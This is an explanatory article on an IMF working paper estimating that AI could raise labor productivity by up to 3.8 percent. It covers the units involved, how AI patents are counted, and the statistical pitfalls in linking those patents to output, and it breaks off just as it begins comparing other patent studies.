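# The IMF working paper estimating that AI could raise labor productivity by up to 3.8 percent

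## What the paper estimates and how to read the numbers

In September 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a working paper on artificial intelligence (AI) and productivity. Its two main findings are that AI invention, as measured by patents, raised output per worker by 0.8 to 1.2% between 2000 and 2017, and that AI could raise aggregate labor productivity, an economy's total output relative to the labor used, by up to 3.8% in the long run.

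The first finding is about the past, and 2017 is a long time ago in this field, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second is a projection, with a figure three to five times as large. The main question the paper raises is how much readers can infer about the second from the first.

The internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer each spread through most of the economy and made productivity grow faster for a time. The economist Syverson (2026) asks whether AI will do the same, by how much and for how long. Productivity growth in the United States, as in most economies, slowed in the middle to late 2000s, and over the 2010s American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year, roughly half its earlier pace. A gain of a few percent from AI would be welcome after that slowdown, but whether it would be large depends on how many years it takes to arrive.

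### What an IMF working paper is

The IMF publishes working papers, which describe research in progress, to draw comments and start debate. Like the others in the series, *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) carries a standard notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. It is therefore more accurate to attribute the 3.8% estimate to the researchers than to the IMF.

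The distinction matters here because the same series includes several other papers on AI that use different methods and reach different answers, which suggests that the IMF has not settled on one number. The closest thing to an official figure comes from the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, who wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. That figure is a growth rate for total output, so it can't be compared with the 3.8% estimate for labor productivity until both are in the same units.

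### Output per worker and total factor productivity

According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), the usual measure of productivity is labor productivity, which is output per unit of labor. Some statistics measure it per worker and others per hour worked. The IMF paper's historical finding is per worker.

The choice between output per worker and output per hour matters when working hours change. Output per worker equals output per hour times hours per worker. If AI let an office do the same work in four days instead of five, and everyone took Friday off, output per hour would rise by a quarter and output per worker would stay the same. Longer hours raise output per worker even if output per hour doesn't change. Over a period in which average hours hardly change, the two measures grow at nearly the same rate.

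Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labor and capital combined. It leaves out the gains that come merely from giving each worker more equipment. The standard way to connect it with labor productivity starts from a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes with what it has:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is the number of workers and A is TFP. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Economists usually set it equal to capital's share of national income, which is about a third in many rich countries. Dividing both sides by L gives output per worker:

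Y/L = A × (K/L)^α

In growth rates, this becomes a sum:

growth in output per worker = TFP growth + α × growth in capital per worker

The last term is the contribution of capital deepening, the rise in the amount of capital each worker uses. Suppose TFP grows by 0.5% a year and capital per worker by 3%. With α at one third, output per worker grows by 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5%. (Fuller versions of the identity add a term for workers' education and experience.)

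AI can raise labor productivity through both terms. A hospital that reads more scans with the same staff and machines has raised its TFP. A company that buys servers so that each employee can run more software has deepened its capital, which raises labor productivity but not TFP. Capital deepening could be large, since Georgieva expects investment in AI to exceed investment in the railroads, the electricity grid and the internet.

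For this reason, a labor productivity figure is normally higher than a TFP figure for the same technology. *Miracle or Myth*, a working paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates AI's contribution at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 points for labor productivity. The second range is about one and a half times the first, a ratio that roughly follows from the identity. When TFP rises, investment becomes more profitable and firms add capital. If capital ends up growing in step with output, the total rise in output per worker is the TFP gain divided by (1 − α), which is 1.5 times the TFP gain when α is one third.

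By this rule of thumb, a 3.8% gain in labor productivity corresponds to a TFP gain of about 2.5%. The conversion is only a textbook way to compare figures from different studies, and the paper derives its 3.8% separately. But comparing 3.8% with a TFP estimate without a similar adjustment overstates the disagreement.

### Level effects and growth effects

The 3.8% is a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in how much the economy produces, spread over a period of years. A growth effect would be a lasting rise in the rate of productivity growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, illustrate the difference with the light bulb. Productivity grew faster as electric light spread. Once everybody had it, growth fell back, but output per hour was permanently higher than it would otherwise have been.

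Converting a level effect into an annual rate requires a time period. If a 3.8 percent gain takes ten years, the annual rate is the one that turns 100 into 103.8 after ten years of compound growth. The same method works for the historical finding, where the period is known.

| Total gain in labor productivity | Years | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 10 | 0.37% |
| 3.8% | 20 | 0.19% |
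| 3.8% | 30 | 0.12% |
| 1.2% (2000 to 2017, upper figure) | 17 | 0.07% |
| 0.8% (2000 to 2017, lower figure) | 17 | 0.05% |

An annual gain of 0.37% would be noticeable, since it would raise an economy's growth from 1.5% a year to almost 1.9%. A gain of 0.12% a year would be hard to detect in the statistics, because productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology.

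The years after the first decade matter just as much. Suppose an economy's labor productivity starts at 100 and would grow at 1.5% a year without AI, reaching about 156 after 30 years. If AI adds 3.8% over the first decade and nothing afterwards, productivity reaches about 162 in year 30, still 3.8% ahead. If AI instead adds the same 0.37% every year for all 30 years, productivity reaches about 175, nearly 12% ahead. The two paths are identical for the first ten years, so even with good productivity data for that decade, economists could not distinguish a level effect (the first path) from a growth effect (the second).

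It is disputed whether AI will raise the level of productivity once or raise its growth rate for a long time. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, identify two kinds of innovation that have long-lasting effects on growth. General purpose technologies are widely adopted, keep improving and lead to further innovations in the industries that use them. Inventions in the method of invention make research itself more productive. If AI is either of these, new gains would keep arriving after the first ones ended, so a fixed percentage would not fully describe its effect. A level estimate would still be meaningful, but only for the channels and period it covers.

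U.S. labor productivity grew 1.5% a year in the 2010s, according to Syverson. At that rate, a 3.8% rise takes about two and a half years, so an economy that received the whole gain would be that far ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Syverson's figure is for output per hour in one country, so the comparison only illustrates the size of the gain and is not a forecast for the United States.

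By the same measure, the historical effect is small. Growth of 1.5% a year for 17 years adds up to about 29%, and an AI contribution of 0.8 to 1.2% would account for something like 3 to 5% of that growth. If AI kept adding to output per worker at its 2000 to 2017 pace, the total would take 53 years to reach 3.8% at the upper figure and 80 years at the lower one. To reach 3.8% within a decade or two, AI would have to raise output per worker several times faster than it did in that period. That is quite possible, given how much more capable and widely used AI has become since 2017, but it needs a separate argument because the historical estimate doesn't support it.

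### "Up to" and "in the long run"

"Up to 3.8%" means that 3.8% is the top of a range. The phrase is consistent with a gain of 3.8%, 2% or 1%, and gives no information about which is most likely. News headlines tend to omit "up to" and so present the maximum as a forecast.

The 3.8% ceiling may be the result for the country that gains most, the result under the most favorable assumptions, or the upper edge of a statistical margin of error. If it is the result for the best-placed country, a finance minister elsewhere should plan for less, however well AI develops. If it comes from an optimistic scenario, good policy and luck might still make it achievable. Related estimates differ widely between countries. Cerutti and colleagues, who used a model of the world economy with several industries, found that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double the effect in low-income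 countries.

Economists use "in the long run" to mean the period after firms have adopted a technology, bought the equipment that goes with it and reorganized their work, with no fixed number of years. In the table above, the annual figure is three times as large over 10 years as over 30, a bigger difference than many that economists argue about.

Both estimates are also relative to a world without AI's contribution, which nobody can observe. The 3.8% therefore does not mean that measured productivity will be 3.8% higher than today. Productivity could stagnate even if AI added the full 3.8%, because an aging workforce or a trade war could reduce it by as much. A productivity boom would not by itself confirm the estimate either.

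### Other IMF figures from the same year

Georgieva's half a percentage point a year would raise world output by about 5.1% over ten years. The 3.8% is about three quarters of that, and if it takes 30 years to arrive, its annual rate is only a quarter of hers. The 3.8% measures labor productivity, however, while her figure is for growth in world output, which also depends on how many people have work. She also separates the boost to supply, which she expects in the future, from the spending on data centers and chips that is already lifting growth. That spending counts toward GDP as soon as it happens, whether or not the data centers ever make anyone more productive.

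Two other IMF texts came out in the same month as the paper and are easy to confuse with it. One is working paper 2026/190, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, September 4, 2026), which is not the source of the 3.8% estimate. It deals with human capital and whether AI will help poorer countries catch up. Imam and Temple argue for investment in "absorptive capacity", the skills that let people learn a technology, adapt it and use it, and they single out economies below a threshold of human capital.

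The other, *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), is a note for the European Union's finance ministers, who met informally in Dublin that September. It cites IMF research that puts Europe's productivity gain at around 1% over five years. Press coverage of the note also focused on jobs. *IMF tells EU ministers AI could boost growth but increase economic strains* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, led with the finding that 60% of workers in advanced Europe are in occupations exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do or assist with a good part of their tasks.

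The 1% matches the result in *AI and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), which simulates AI adoption in 31 European countries. Much of the difference between 1% and 3.8% comes from what the two numbers measure. The 1% is a central estimate of the gain in TFP over five years, while the 3.8% is a maximum gain in labor productivity with no end date. Multiplying the European figure by 1.5 to allow for capital deepening gives a labor productivity gain of 1.5% over five years. At that pace, the gain would pass 3.8% in the thirteenth year.

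The working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, July 2026) also examines the total gains from AI, but it starts from how people use AI now. Fan and Nguyen built their measures from Anthropic Economic Index data for January 2025 to February 2026, which track how people in different countries use Anthropic's AI models. They found that in developing economies, a small group of professionals generates virtually all of the value from using AI. An aggregate figure like the 3.8% cannot show this concentration, since the same total could come from small gains in most workplaces or large gains in a few.

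## Counting AI invention with patents

The usage data in Fan and Nguyen's working paper begin in January 2025, too late for a study of the years after 2000, so the IMF paper's historical finding relies on patents. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application date, and in return the inventor must describe it publicly. Patent offices therefore have dated descriptions of inventions from long before anyone surveyed companies about AI.

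To measure AI invention with patents, researchers decide which patents concern AI, date each invention, and assign it to the countries, industries or occupations whose productivity they want to explain. The IMF paper's headline finding refers only to AI patent activity between 2000 and 2017. It does not specify the definition of an AI patent, the database, the number of patents or the rule for assigning them, and any of these could change the estimate of 0.8 to 1.2%. The methods described here are common in the field but not necessarily the ones the paper used.

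Suppose a German maker of factory cameras develops a system that photographs glass bottles on a conveyor belt and learns from labeled pictures to recognize hairline cracks. The company applies for a German patent in March 2012.

### Deciding which patents are about AI

The simplest method is to count patents by technology code. Examiners give each application one or more codes from the International Patent Classification (IPC), which patent offices around the world share. The code G06N, for example, covers computing based on particular kinds of model, including neural networks. Researchers choose a list of codes and count every patent that has at least one of them. This is easy to do in any language, but examiners often classify an invention by its purpose. The bottle inspector might get one code for detecting flaws with light (G01N 21/88) and another for image analysis (G06T 7), but none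 for neural networks, so a list containing only G06N would miss it. Adding all image analysis codes would catch it, but would also count many programs that sharpen or measure pictures without machine learning.

Researchers can also search the text of patents for terms such as "machine learning" or "neural network". This finds AI in any field of technology, but it depends on the words patent lawyers use, which change over time. A patent filed in 2000 might use "expert system" or "fuzzy logic" instead. If the abstract in the illustration mentioned only "a trained classification unit" and a later paragraph mentioned neural networks, only a full-text search would find the patent. But full-text searches also pick up patents that mention machine learning once, in a list of optional features.

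Parteka and Kordalska (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and productivity*, note that progress in machine learning has made it possible to count AI patents more accurately. Experts label a sample of patents as AI or not, and a program trained on that sample scores the rest. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has classified American patents this way, with separate categories for technologies such as speech, vision and planning. A trained classifier can recognize an AI patent from its whole description even if no single word or classification code identifies it. However, the results depend on which patents the experts labeled as AI and on how high a score a patent needs to count.

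The resulting counts differ enormously. Parteka and Kordalska give shares from both OECD data and the USPTO:

| Data | Patents covered | Share that are AI, early | Share that are AI, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Applicants in OECD countries | 0.89% (2000) | 1.80% (2016) |
| USPTO | U.S. applications | 9% (2002) | 16% (2018) |

The American shares are about nine or ten times as high. The two rows cover different sets of patents, but that can't explain most of the gap, because the United States belongs to the OECD and files a large part of the OECD's patents. Even if no other member had any AI patents, an American share of 16% would put the OECD share above 1.8% as long as Americans filed more than about a ninth of the total, which they do. So the USPTO must be using a much broader definition of AI.

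The two series agree much better on growth. The OECD share doubled in 16 years, and the USPTO share rose by a factor of almost 1.8 over a similar period. This is mildly reassuring for the IMF estimate, because a study that relates percentage changes in patents to changes in output would give similar results with either series, provided the two definitions also agree on which countries or industries grew fastest. A study that uses the absolute number of patents could give different results depending on the series.

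A broad definition can also distort growth. Take 100,000 patents of which 5,000 really concern AI, and a classifier that catches 90% of the AI patents but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will report 4,500 genuine AI patents plus 4,750 false ones, so more than half of its "AI patents" have nothing to do with AI. If the true number then doubles to 10,000, the classifier's total rises from 9,250 to 13,500, an increase of 46% instead of 100%. Even a small error rate matters a lot when most patents are about something else. (These figures are invented, and do not describe the USPTO's classifier.)

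### Dating each invention and counting it once

A patent has several dates, the earliest of which is usually the first filing. Most offices publish an application about 18 months after that. A grant, if it comes, often takes several years. Under an international treaty, an applicant who applies in other countries within 12 months of the first filing keeps the original date.

In the illustration, the German company applies in the United States and Japan in March 2013, the German office publishes the first application in September 2013, and the USPTO grants a patent in 2015. Three offices then have records of one invention. Researchers combine these records into a patent family, which counts once and takes the date of the first filing, here 2012. Without this step, the bottle inspector would count three times, while an equally useful invention patented only in Germany would count once. Adding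 up national records gives extra weight to large exporters, which tend to file in many countries.

A patent's filing date is closer to the time of invention than its grant date, which depends partly on how long the patent office takes. AI patenting grew quickly in the mid-2010s, so the choice of date matters for a study that ends in 2017. If patents took three years to grant, counting by grant date would leave out most inventions filed from 2015 on. Counting by filing date would include them, though few would have had time to affect production by 2017.

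The most recent years in any patent database are incomplete because many applications are still unpublished or haven't reached the database. Parteka and Kordalska's 2023 article uses AI patent data that end in 2016. Such delays explain why a patent series stops a few years early, but they don't account for all of the nine years between the end of the IMF paper's historical period and its publication.

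### Assigning patents to countries, industries and occupations

A patent can be counted under the country of the applicant, usually the company that owns it, or divided among the countries where the inventors live. If one of the bottle inspector's three inventors lives in Austria, counting by applicant assigns the whole patent to Germany, while counting by inventor assigns a third of it to Austria. The choice makes little difference for broad groups of countries. In Parteka and Kordalska's data for 2016, AI made up 1.80% of OECD patents by applicant and 1.78% by inventor, compared with 2.17% and 2.28% outside the OECD. The difference could be much larger for a small country that hosts foreign companies' laboratories.

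Large countries have more patents simply because they are large. To compare countries, Parteka and Kordalska also divide patents by the number of people employed, and they use five-year averages so that one unusual year doesn't dominate.

Assigning patents to industries is harder, because the industry that invents something is often not the one that uses it. The camera maker belongs to the instruments industry, but if the system works, the productivity gain appears mainly in glass factories and bottling plants. Researchers therefore use a concordance, a table that converts technology codes into industries. Some concordances draw on Canadian patents from the 1970s to the 1990s, for which examiners recorded which industry would make each invention and which would use it. A table of users might assign 60% of the bottle-inspection patent to glassmaking, 30% to food and drink and 10% to pharmaceuticals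 (these numbers are also invented). The split is an average over all patents with the same code, so it can be badly wrong for any one of them. An old table may also be a poor guide to AI, since software can move between industries more easily than most machines.

*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) takes a different approach, using IPC codes to rank technological domains by how much AI invention takes place in them, which it calls AI readiness. The researchers first rank the codes by how many times each appears in AI patents, which favors big domains. An appendix adds an alternative ranking by how often a code appears in AI patents relative to all patents. A domain with 1,000 AI patents out of 100,000 would rank above one with 200 out of 1,000 by number, but below it by share (1% against 20%). The researchers redo the ranking by share each year and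 divide the codes into ten equal groups.

This kind of measure can be circular, because a company that is already good at AI may file many AI patents and so make its whole domain appear more ready for AI. To check for this, the researchers reran the analysis without the listed companies that had applied for AI patents. The payoff from a company's own AI capability, measured in revenue per employee, was still larger in domains with high readiness, so it is less likely that a few companies with many patents produced the result. An estimate that links an industry's output to its own AI patents needs a similar check.

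Researchers can also link patents to jobs, as in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023). They usually start with a database of work tasks, such as the one the U.S. Department of Labor maintains. A program compares the text of each patent with each task, either by looking for matching pairs of verbs and objects or by converting both texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. For example, a hypothetical patent for "detecting cracks in glass containers" would match a task like "inspect products for defects" and add to the AI exposure of quality inspectors. A job's exposure score depends on how many of its tasks match AI patents and how closely.

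A match between a patented invention and a task, such as inspecting for cracks, shows that the two are about the same thing, but not whether the machine replaces the inspector or helps the inspector catch more cracks, or whether any factory bought one.

If the IMF paper assigns each patent to the country where the invention was made, its estimate leaves out gains in countries that mainly import AI, unless it also tracks how technology crosses borders. In the illustration, bottling plants in Poland might gain more from the German camera than any factory in Germany does.

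### What patent counts leave out

A company that runs its software on its own servers can often keep the method secret, and has little reason to describe it in a patent. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its architecture or training method. Other researchers publish their methods for anyone to use, which may add nothing to the patent count. Some methods are both published and submitted for a patent, though. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and Google also applied for a patent on it.

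A patent count can be useful without including every invention, as long as it rises and falls with invention as a whole. One check is to compare patents with scientific publications, and Parteka and Kordalska collected data on both. In OECD countries, AI's share of publications nearly doubled, from 0.71% in 2000 to 1.38% in 2017, and its share of patents grew at a similar rate. Outside the OECD, AI's share of publications also nearly doubled, from 1.16% to 2.16%, but its share of patents rose more than fivefold, from 0.40% in 2000 to 2.17% in 2016. The similar growth in the OECD is good evidence that patents track AI research there. The much faster growth in patents elsewhere could mean that companies were turning more research into products, or only that they were filing more patents on the same amount of research.

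Patent counts also depend on national rules and incentives. European law excludes computer programs "as such" from patents, so applicants must show that their software solves a technical problem. The bottle inspector would probably pass, but a program for setting prices might not. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that implementing an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable, which made many software patents harder to obtain. For many years, local governments in China encouraged companies to file more patents by paying them to do so.

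Despite these differences, patents are easier to compare between countries than most measures of innovation, because patent offices share a classification and publish similar documents. Parteka and Kordalska's data also start in the mid-1980s, which gives researchers decades of observations for dozens of countries. Comparing each country with itself over time removes constant differences in the rules, but not the effects of changes during the IMF paper's period, which include the 2014 ruling and much of the growth in Chinese patenting.

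**Differences in value.** Most patents earn their owners little, but a few are worth a great deal. A simple count gives the transformer patent the same weight as a patent on a minor variation of the bottle inspector. Researchers can give more weight to patents that later patents cite often, that owners pay to renew, or that applicants file in several countries. These weights help, but citation counts are least reliable for recent patents because citations take years to accumulate. The weights also measure importance to other inventors or value to the owner, which may differ from the effect on national output. Even if Google collected no royalties on the transformer, the design could raise productivity in every company that uses a language model.

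The most serious limitation of patent counts for a study of productivity is that an economy can use a great deal of AI while inventing very little. Parteka and Kordalska separate the production effect of developing AI from the adoption effect of using it, and they study only the first. Other researchers have measured the adoption of related technologies by counting robot installations or tracking trade in advanced machines. AI software is harder to observe because it crosses borders without passing through customs and often arrives as an update to a program that a company already has.

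*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites French evidence from Calvino and Fontanelli that companies using AI are more productive mostly because productive companies are the ones that adopt it. This selection effect does not explain most of the advantage of companies that develop AI in-house. The result gives some support to using patents, which are more likely to identify developers than buyers, but it also makes it risky to apply a patent-based estimate to an economy in which most companies buy their AI.

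Patents also let researchers observe an invention before the productivity gain. The camera maker in the illustration files in 2012, and a glass factory might install the system in 2016. Data on AI use often show adoption and higher productivity at the same time, which makes it hard to know whether AI made a company productive or a productive company could afford AI. An earlier patent date does not prove that AI caused the gain, because companies may file patents when they expect demand to grow.

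### What AI patents covered from 2000 to 2017, and what has changed

The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents, surveyed AI patents in its 2019 *Technology Trends* report. About half involved computer vision, which includes face recognition, reading scanned text and inspecting products. Most AI patents of this period had little to do with chatbots. Machine learning appeared in about 40% (a patent can be in both groups). Patent filings for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, rose from 118 in 2013 to 2,399 in 2016.

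A typical AI patent from these years therefore covers a system for one narrow job, such as recognizing a license plate, controlling a machine or filtering email. The bottle inspector is another example. Gains from such inventions would show up mainly in the factories, vehicles and phones that contained them, and an estimate for 2000 to 2017 measures that kind of gain.

WIPO counted about 54,000 inventions from 2014 to 2023 in generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code. Patent offices published more than a quarter of them in 2023. More of them involved images and video than text. Generative AI was still only about 6% of AI patents in 2023, although ChatGPT had by then made it the best-known kind of AI, so patent counts from that year are a poor guide to which AI people were using.

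The shift also makes it harder to extend the historical measure to the present. A keyword list from 2017 would not contain "large language model", and a classifier trained on older patents might miss newer ones. Researchers can update both, but then part of any increase after 2017 will come from the new definition. Researchers also have less reason to assume that invention and use rise and fall together, because one general-purpose model can now inspect bottles, draft contracts and write software for millions of customers without a separate patent for each use.

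## From patents to output per worker, 2000 to 2017

Patent records contain no data on output. To conclude that AI patent activity raised output per worker by 0.8 to 1.2% between 2000 and 2017, researchers have to check whether output per worker grew faster where there were more AI patents, and then argue that AI was the reason.

To judge the finding, a reader needs details that the headline leaves out: whether the researchers compared countries, industries or companies, what they held constant, how wide the margin of error is, and what they assume would have happened with less AI invention. Economists usually study such questions with a panel regression, a statistical comparison that follows many units over many years. The IMF researchers may have used another design, but most of the same difficulties would arise.

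### A typical regression of output on AI patents

Take a data set in which each row is one industry in one country in one year, such as German glassmaking in 2012. A typical equation would be:

ln(Y/L)_it = β × ln(1 + S_i,t−2) + γ × X_it + μ_i + λ_t + ε_it

The subscript i stands for the country and industry, and t for the year. The terms are:

- ln(Y/L) is the natural logarithm of output per worker. Logarithms turn percentage differences into simple ones, so a rise of 0.01 means about 1% more output per worker.
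- S is the stock of AI patents two years earlier, which allows some time for companies to put the inventions to use. The 1 is there because zero has no logarithm, and without it the industries with no AI patents would drop out.
- β is the number the researchers want. If β is 0.01, an industry whose AI patents double has output per worker about 0.7% higher.
- X is a set of controls, such as other patents, workers' education and equipment per worker, and γ is their effect.
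- μ is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each industry in each country. It removes permanent differences, so the regression compares German glassmaking with itself in other years and not with Portuguese shoemaking.
- λ is a year effect, which removes whatever happened to everyone in the same year, such as the 2009 recession.
- ε is everything else that affects output per worker.

An invention can stay useful for years, which is why researchers often use a stock of patents instead of the number filed in one year. They build it up like this:

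S_t = (1 − δ) × S_t−1 + P_t

P is the number of new patents, and δ is the share of the old stock that becomes obsolete each year. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* uses the common δ values of 10% and 15% for a company's stock of all patents, but measures AI with a yearly count of AI filings. 100 patents from 2000 count as about 6 by 2017 if δ is 15%, and about 17 if it is 10%.

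The meaning of β depends on the controls in X. If X includes equipment per worker, the regression holds equipment constant, and β excludes gains from additional machines that companies bought because of AI. β is then closer to an effect on TFP, even though the outcome is output per worker. If X omits equipment, β includes those gains, but also gains from machines that companies bought for unrelated reasons.

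The regression can only detect the extra gain in industries and countries with more AI patents than others. If AI had raised output per worker by the same percentage in every industry of every country, the year effects, λ, would absorb the entire gain and β would be zero.

Researchers who compare whole countries have little data. Forty countries over 18 years give 720 rows, but these cover only 40 national histories. Splitting each country into 20 industries gives 14,400 rows and lets researchers use a separate year effect for each country, so that they don't mistake the effect of a tax reform or a national housing boom for an effect of AI. Company data are more plentiful still, but a company's accounts don't show how its inventions affected its customers and competitors.

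### From a coefficient to a percentage

The coefficient β measures the gain in output per worker for a given rise in patents. To get the total gain for 2000 to 2017, researchers multiply β by the difference between actual patents and those that would have existed in an alternative history.

Suppose β is 0.01 and the average industry's stock of AI patents grew from 100 in 2000 to 300 in 2017. (These numbers are invented.) If the stock would otherwise have stayed at 100, the gain is:

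0.01 × [ln(301) − ln(101)] = 0.01 × 1.09 = 0.0109

That is about 1.1%. Other alternative histories give quite different answers from the same coefficient and the same patents:

| Alternative history (invented numbers) | AI patent stock in 2017 without the extra invention | Gain in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents stay at their 2000 level | 100 | 1.1% |
| AI patents grow only as fast as other patents | 150 | 0.7% |
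| There are no AI patents at all | 0 | 5.9% |

The last figure is so large because the formula uses a logarithm, which gives an industry's first AI patent the same effect as the 101 patents that take it from 100 to 201. Few economists would believe that. For the biggest inventors, a comparison with no AI patents also means estimating the effect of having none from data in which they always had some. So the IMF finding is more naturally read as a comparison with fewer AI patents, such as a world where AI invention had not grown after 2000. If the researchers did compare with a world of no AI patents, the result would depend heavily on how they handled the zeros.

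β can also be inferred from the size of the effect. AI's share of patents in OECD countries doubled between 2000 and 2016 in Parteka and Kordalska's data. If the IMF paper's measure of AI also doubled, an effect of 0.8 to 1.2% would imply a β between about 0.012 and 0.017. If AI patents rose tenfold, β would be 0.003 to 0.005. In either case the relationship is weak, and a small bias in the data or the method could be as large as the effect itself.

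### Why the result is a range

The range of 0.8 to 1.2% may be a 95% confidence interval. If so, the central estimate would be 1.0% with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, which would be remarkably precise for an economy-wide effect over 17 years.

The two ends seem more likely to come from different versions of the analysis, such as a narrow and a broad definition of AI, two sets of controls, or two groups of countries. In that case, the uncertainty is wider than the range, because each end has its own margin of error. With a hypothetical standard error of 0.4 points, the margin would run from about 0 to 1.6% for the lower estimate and from 0.4 to 2.0% for the upper one, so 0.8% would not be the worst case.

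AI invention is also very concentrated, so a few observations can determine a regression coefficient. In the data on medical device companies, the average number of AI devices a company had accumulated by a given year was 0.126, and the maximum was 64. For AI publications, the average was 0.86 and the maximum was 1,328. The United States, China, Japan and South Korea have filed most of the world's AI patents. Researchers can test how much a result depends on the biggest inventors by rerunning the regression without each of them in turn. If the estimated gain fell from 1% to 0.3% without China, the original estimate would mostly reflect China's experience rather than a general effect of AI.

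### Productive industries may patent more

High productivity may lead to AI patents as well as result from them, because industries that are doing well have more money for research. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* guarded against a similar problem by excluding companies with AI patents, but a study of how those patents affect output has to include those companies.

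It takes surprisingly little of this reverse causation to produce an effect of the size the IMF paper reports. Imagine that AI patents do nothing for output at all. An industry whose output per worker grows 1% more than average simply files 1% more AI patents, because it can afford to. Imagine also that growth in AI patents varies ten times as much between industries as growth in output per worker does, which is plausible for a new technology that some industries took up early and others ignored. The coefficient in a simple regression equals the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of patents. Here it comes to:

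β = 1 / 10² = 0.01

This coefficient is the same one that gave a gain of 1.1% in the earlier example, but here it is entirely spurious. Productivity would explain only 1% of the differences in AI patenting between industries, so nobody would notice its effect by looking at the patent data. With about 400 independent observations, the coefficient would still pass the usual test of statistical significance.

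Fixed effects don't solve this problem. They remove the permanent advantage of, say, Swiss drugmaking over other industries, but not the effect of a good decade in which Swiss drugmakers both grew and patented more. Using patents from two years earlier helps if the money comes before the patents, but not if companies file patents because they expect growth.

Researchers can test for reverse causation by adding future patents to the equation. Patents from 2012 cannot have raised output in 2010, so if they appear to, either productive industries patent more or some third factor raises both. The test is easy to run, and researchers can be more confident in an estimate that passes it than in one that only uses lags.

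A stronger remedy is an instrument, a variable that changes AI patenting but has no other connection with output per worker. One candidate for a Danish industry is the number of AI patents in the same industry in other countries. This count reflects what AI has become able to do there, and a good year for Danish companies hardly affects it. But a worldwide boom in the industry would raise both foreign patents and Danish output. Another candidate is a company's distance from the nearest center of AI research, which the medical device study records. Companies near a center may well invent more AI, but they also have better engineers to hire and more investors nearby, either of which could raise productivity without AI.

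If the 0.8 to 1.2% comes from a regression with only fixed effects and lagged patents, and no instrument, it is closer to a correlation than to a measured causal effect.

### AI patents may stand in for other computing

Industries that invent AI also tend to buy a lot of computers, employ many programmers and have good data. Each of these could have raised output per worker between 2000 and 2017 without machine learning. Parteka and Kordalska distinguish AI, which can learn and improve, from other software, which typically follows a program written in advance. The distinction is clear enough in principle but harder to apply in practice, because the same team often writes both kinds of software with the same budget.

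U.S. labor productivity outside farming grew an average of 2% a year from 2017 to 2024, 1.2 points faster than from 2012 to 2017. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) estimate that software products and software research accounted for half of that growth and half of the acceleration. These figures imply that productivity grew 0.8% a year in the earlier period, with software contributing about 0.4 points.

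The IMF paper's estimated historical effect is only 0.05 to 0.07 percentage points a year. If even a sixth of software's 0.4-point contribution were wrongly attributed to AI patents, that would account for the whole estimate. The comparison is rough, because the software figure covers one country over five years and measures output per hour instead of per worker, but it shows how carefully the effect of AI needs to be separated from that of other computing.

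Studies usually try to isolate the effect of AI by controlling for investment in computers and software and for patents outside AI. How well this works depends on the data. National accounts record purchased software fairly well, but they estimate the value of software that companies write for themselves from programmers' pay. If the control measures computing poorly, the estimated effect of AI patents will still include part of the effect of computing.

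Controlling for software and computers also removes part of AI's effect, because companies use AI by running software on computers. The estimate is probably too high without these controls and perhaps too low with them. Reporting both estimates would be sensible and would produce a range like the IMF paper's.

Another useful test is to replace AI patents with patents on ordinary software, such as databases and payment systems. If the coefficient is the same, the regression measures the effect of inventing software, or of being the type of industry that invents it, and there is no particular reason to attribute the effect to AI.

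### Gains and losses outside the industries that patent

A regression compares industries that have many AI patents with industries that have few. The implicit assumption is that the second group shows what would have happened without AI, which is wrong if AI inventions affect both groups.

If industries with AI patents gain 3%, and their customers, who have no patents, gain 1% from better and cheaper equipment, the regression shows a difference of 2%, and the year effects absorb the customers' gain. The estimate is then too low for the industries with patents and leaves out their customers' gain entirely. The bottling plants that buy a German company's inspection camera are an example of such customers.

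Competition has the opposite effect. If a parcel company with AI route planning takes customers from a rival, its output per worker rises and the rival's falls, at least until the rival lays off drivers. If one gains 2% and the other loses 2%, the regression shows a difference of 4%, although together they deliver no more parcels than before. This mainly affects studies of companies. In industry data, the gain and the loss cancel out, although an industry can still lose business to the same industry abroad.

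*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) measured how much American companies' research spending in general helped and hurt other companies. The benefits were larger than the losses, and research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. If AI invention is similar, comparing patenting industries with others would understate the total gain. However, the data are from the 1980s and 1990s, when software was a smaller part of research.

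Researchers can measure gains that cross borders by adding a second patent variable for AI patents in other countries, weighted by how much the home country imports from each. This works better for machines than for downloaded software, which trade statistics may miss.

### How other patent studies reach different results

Three other studies also relate AI patents to productivity, and each finds something different.

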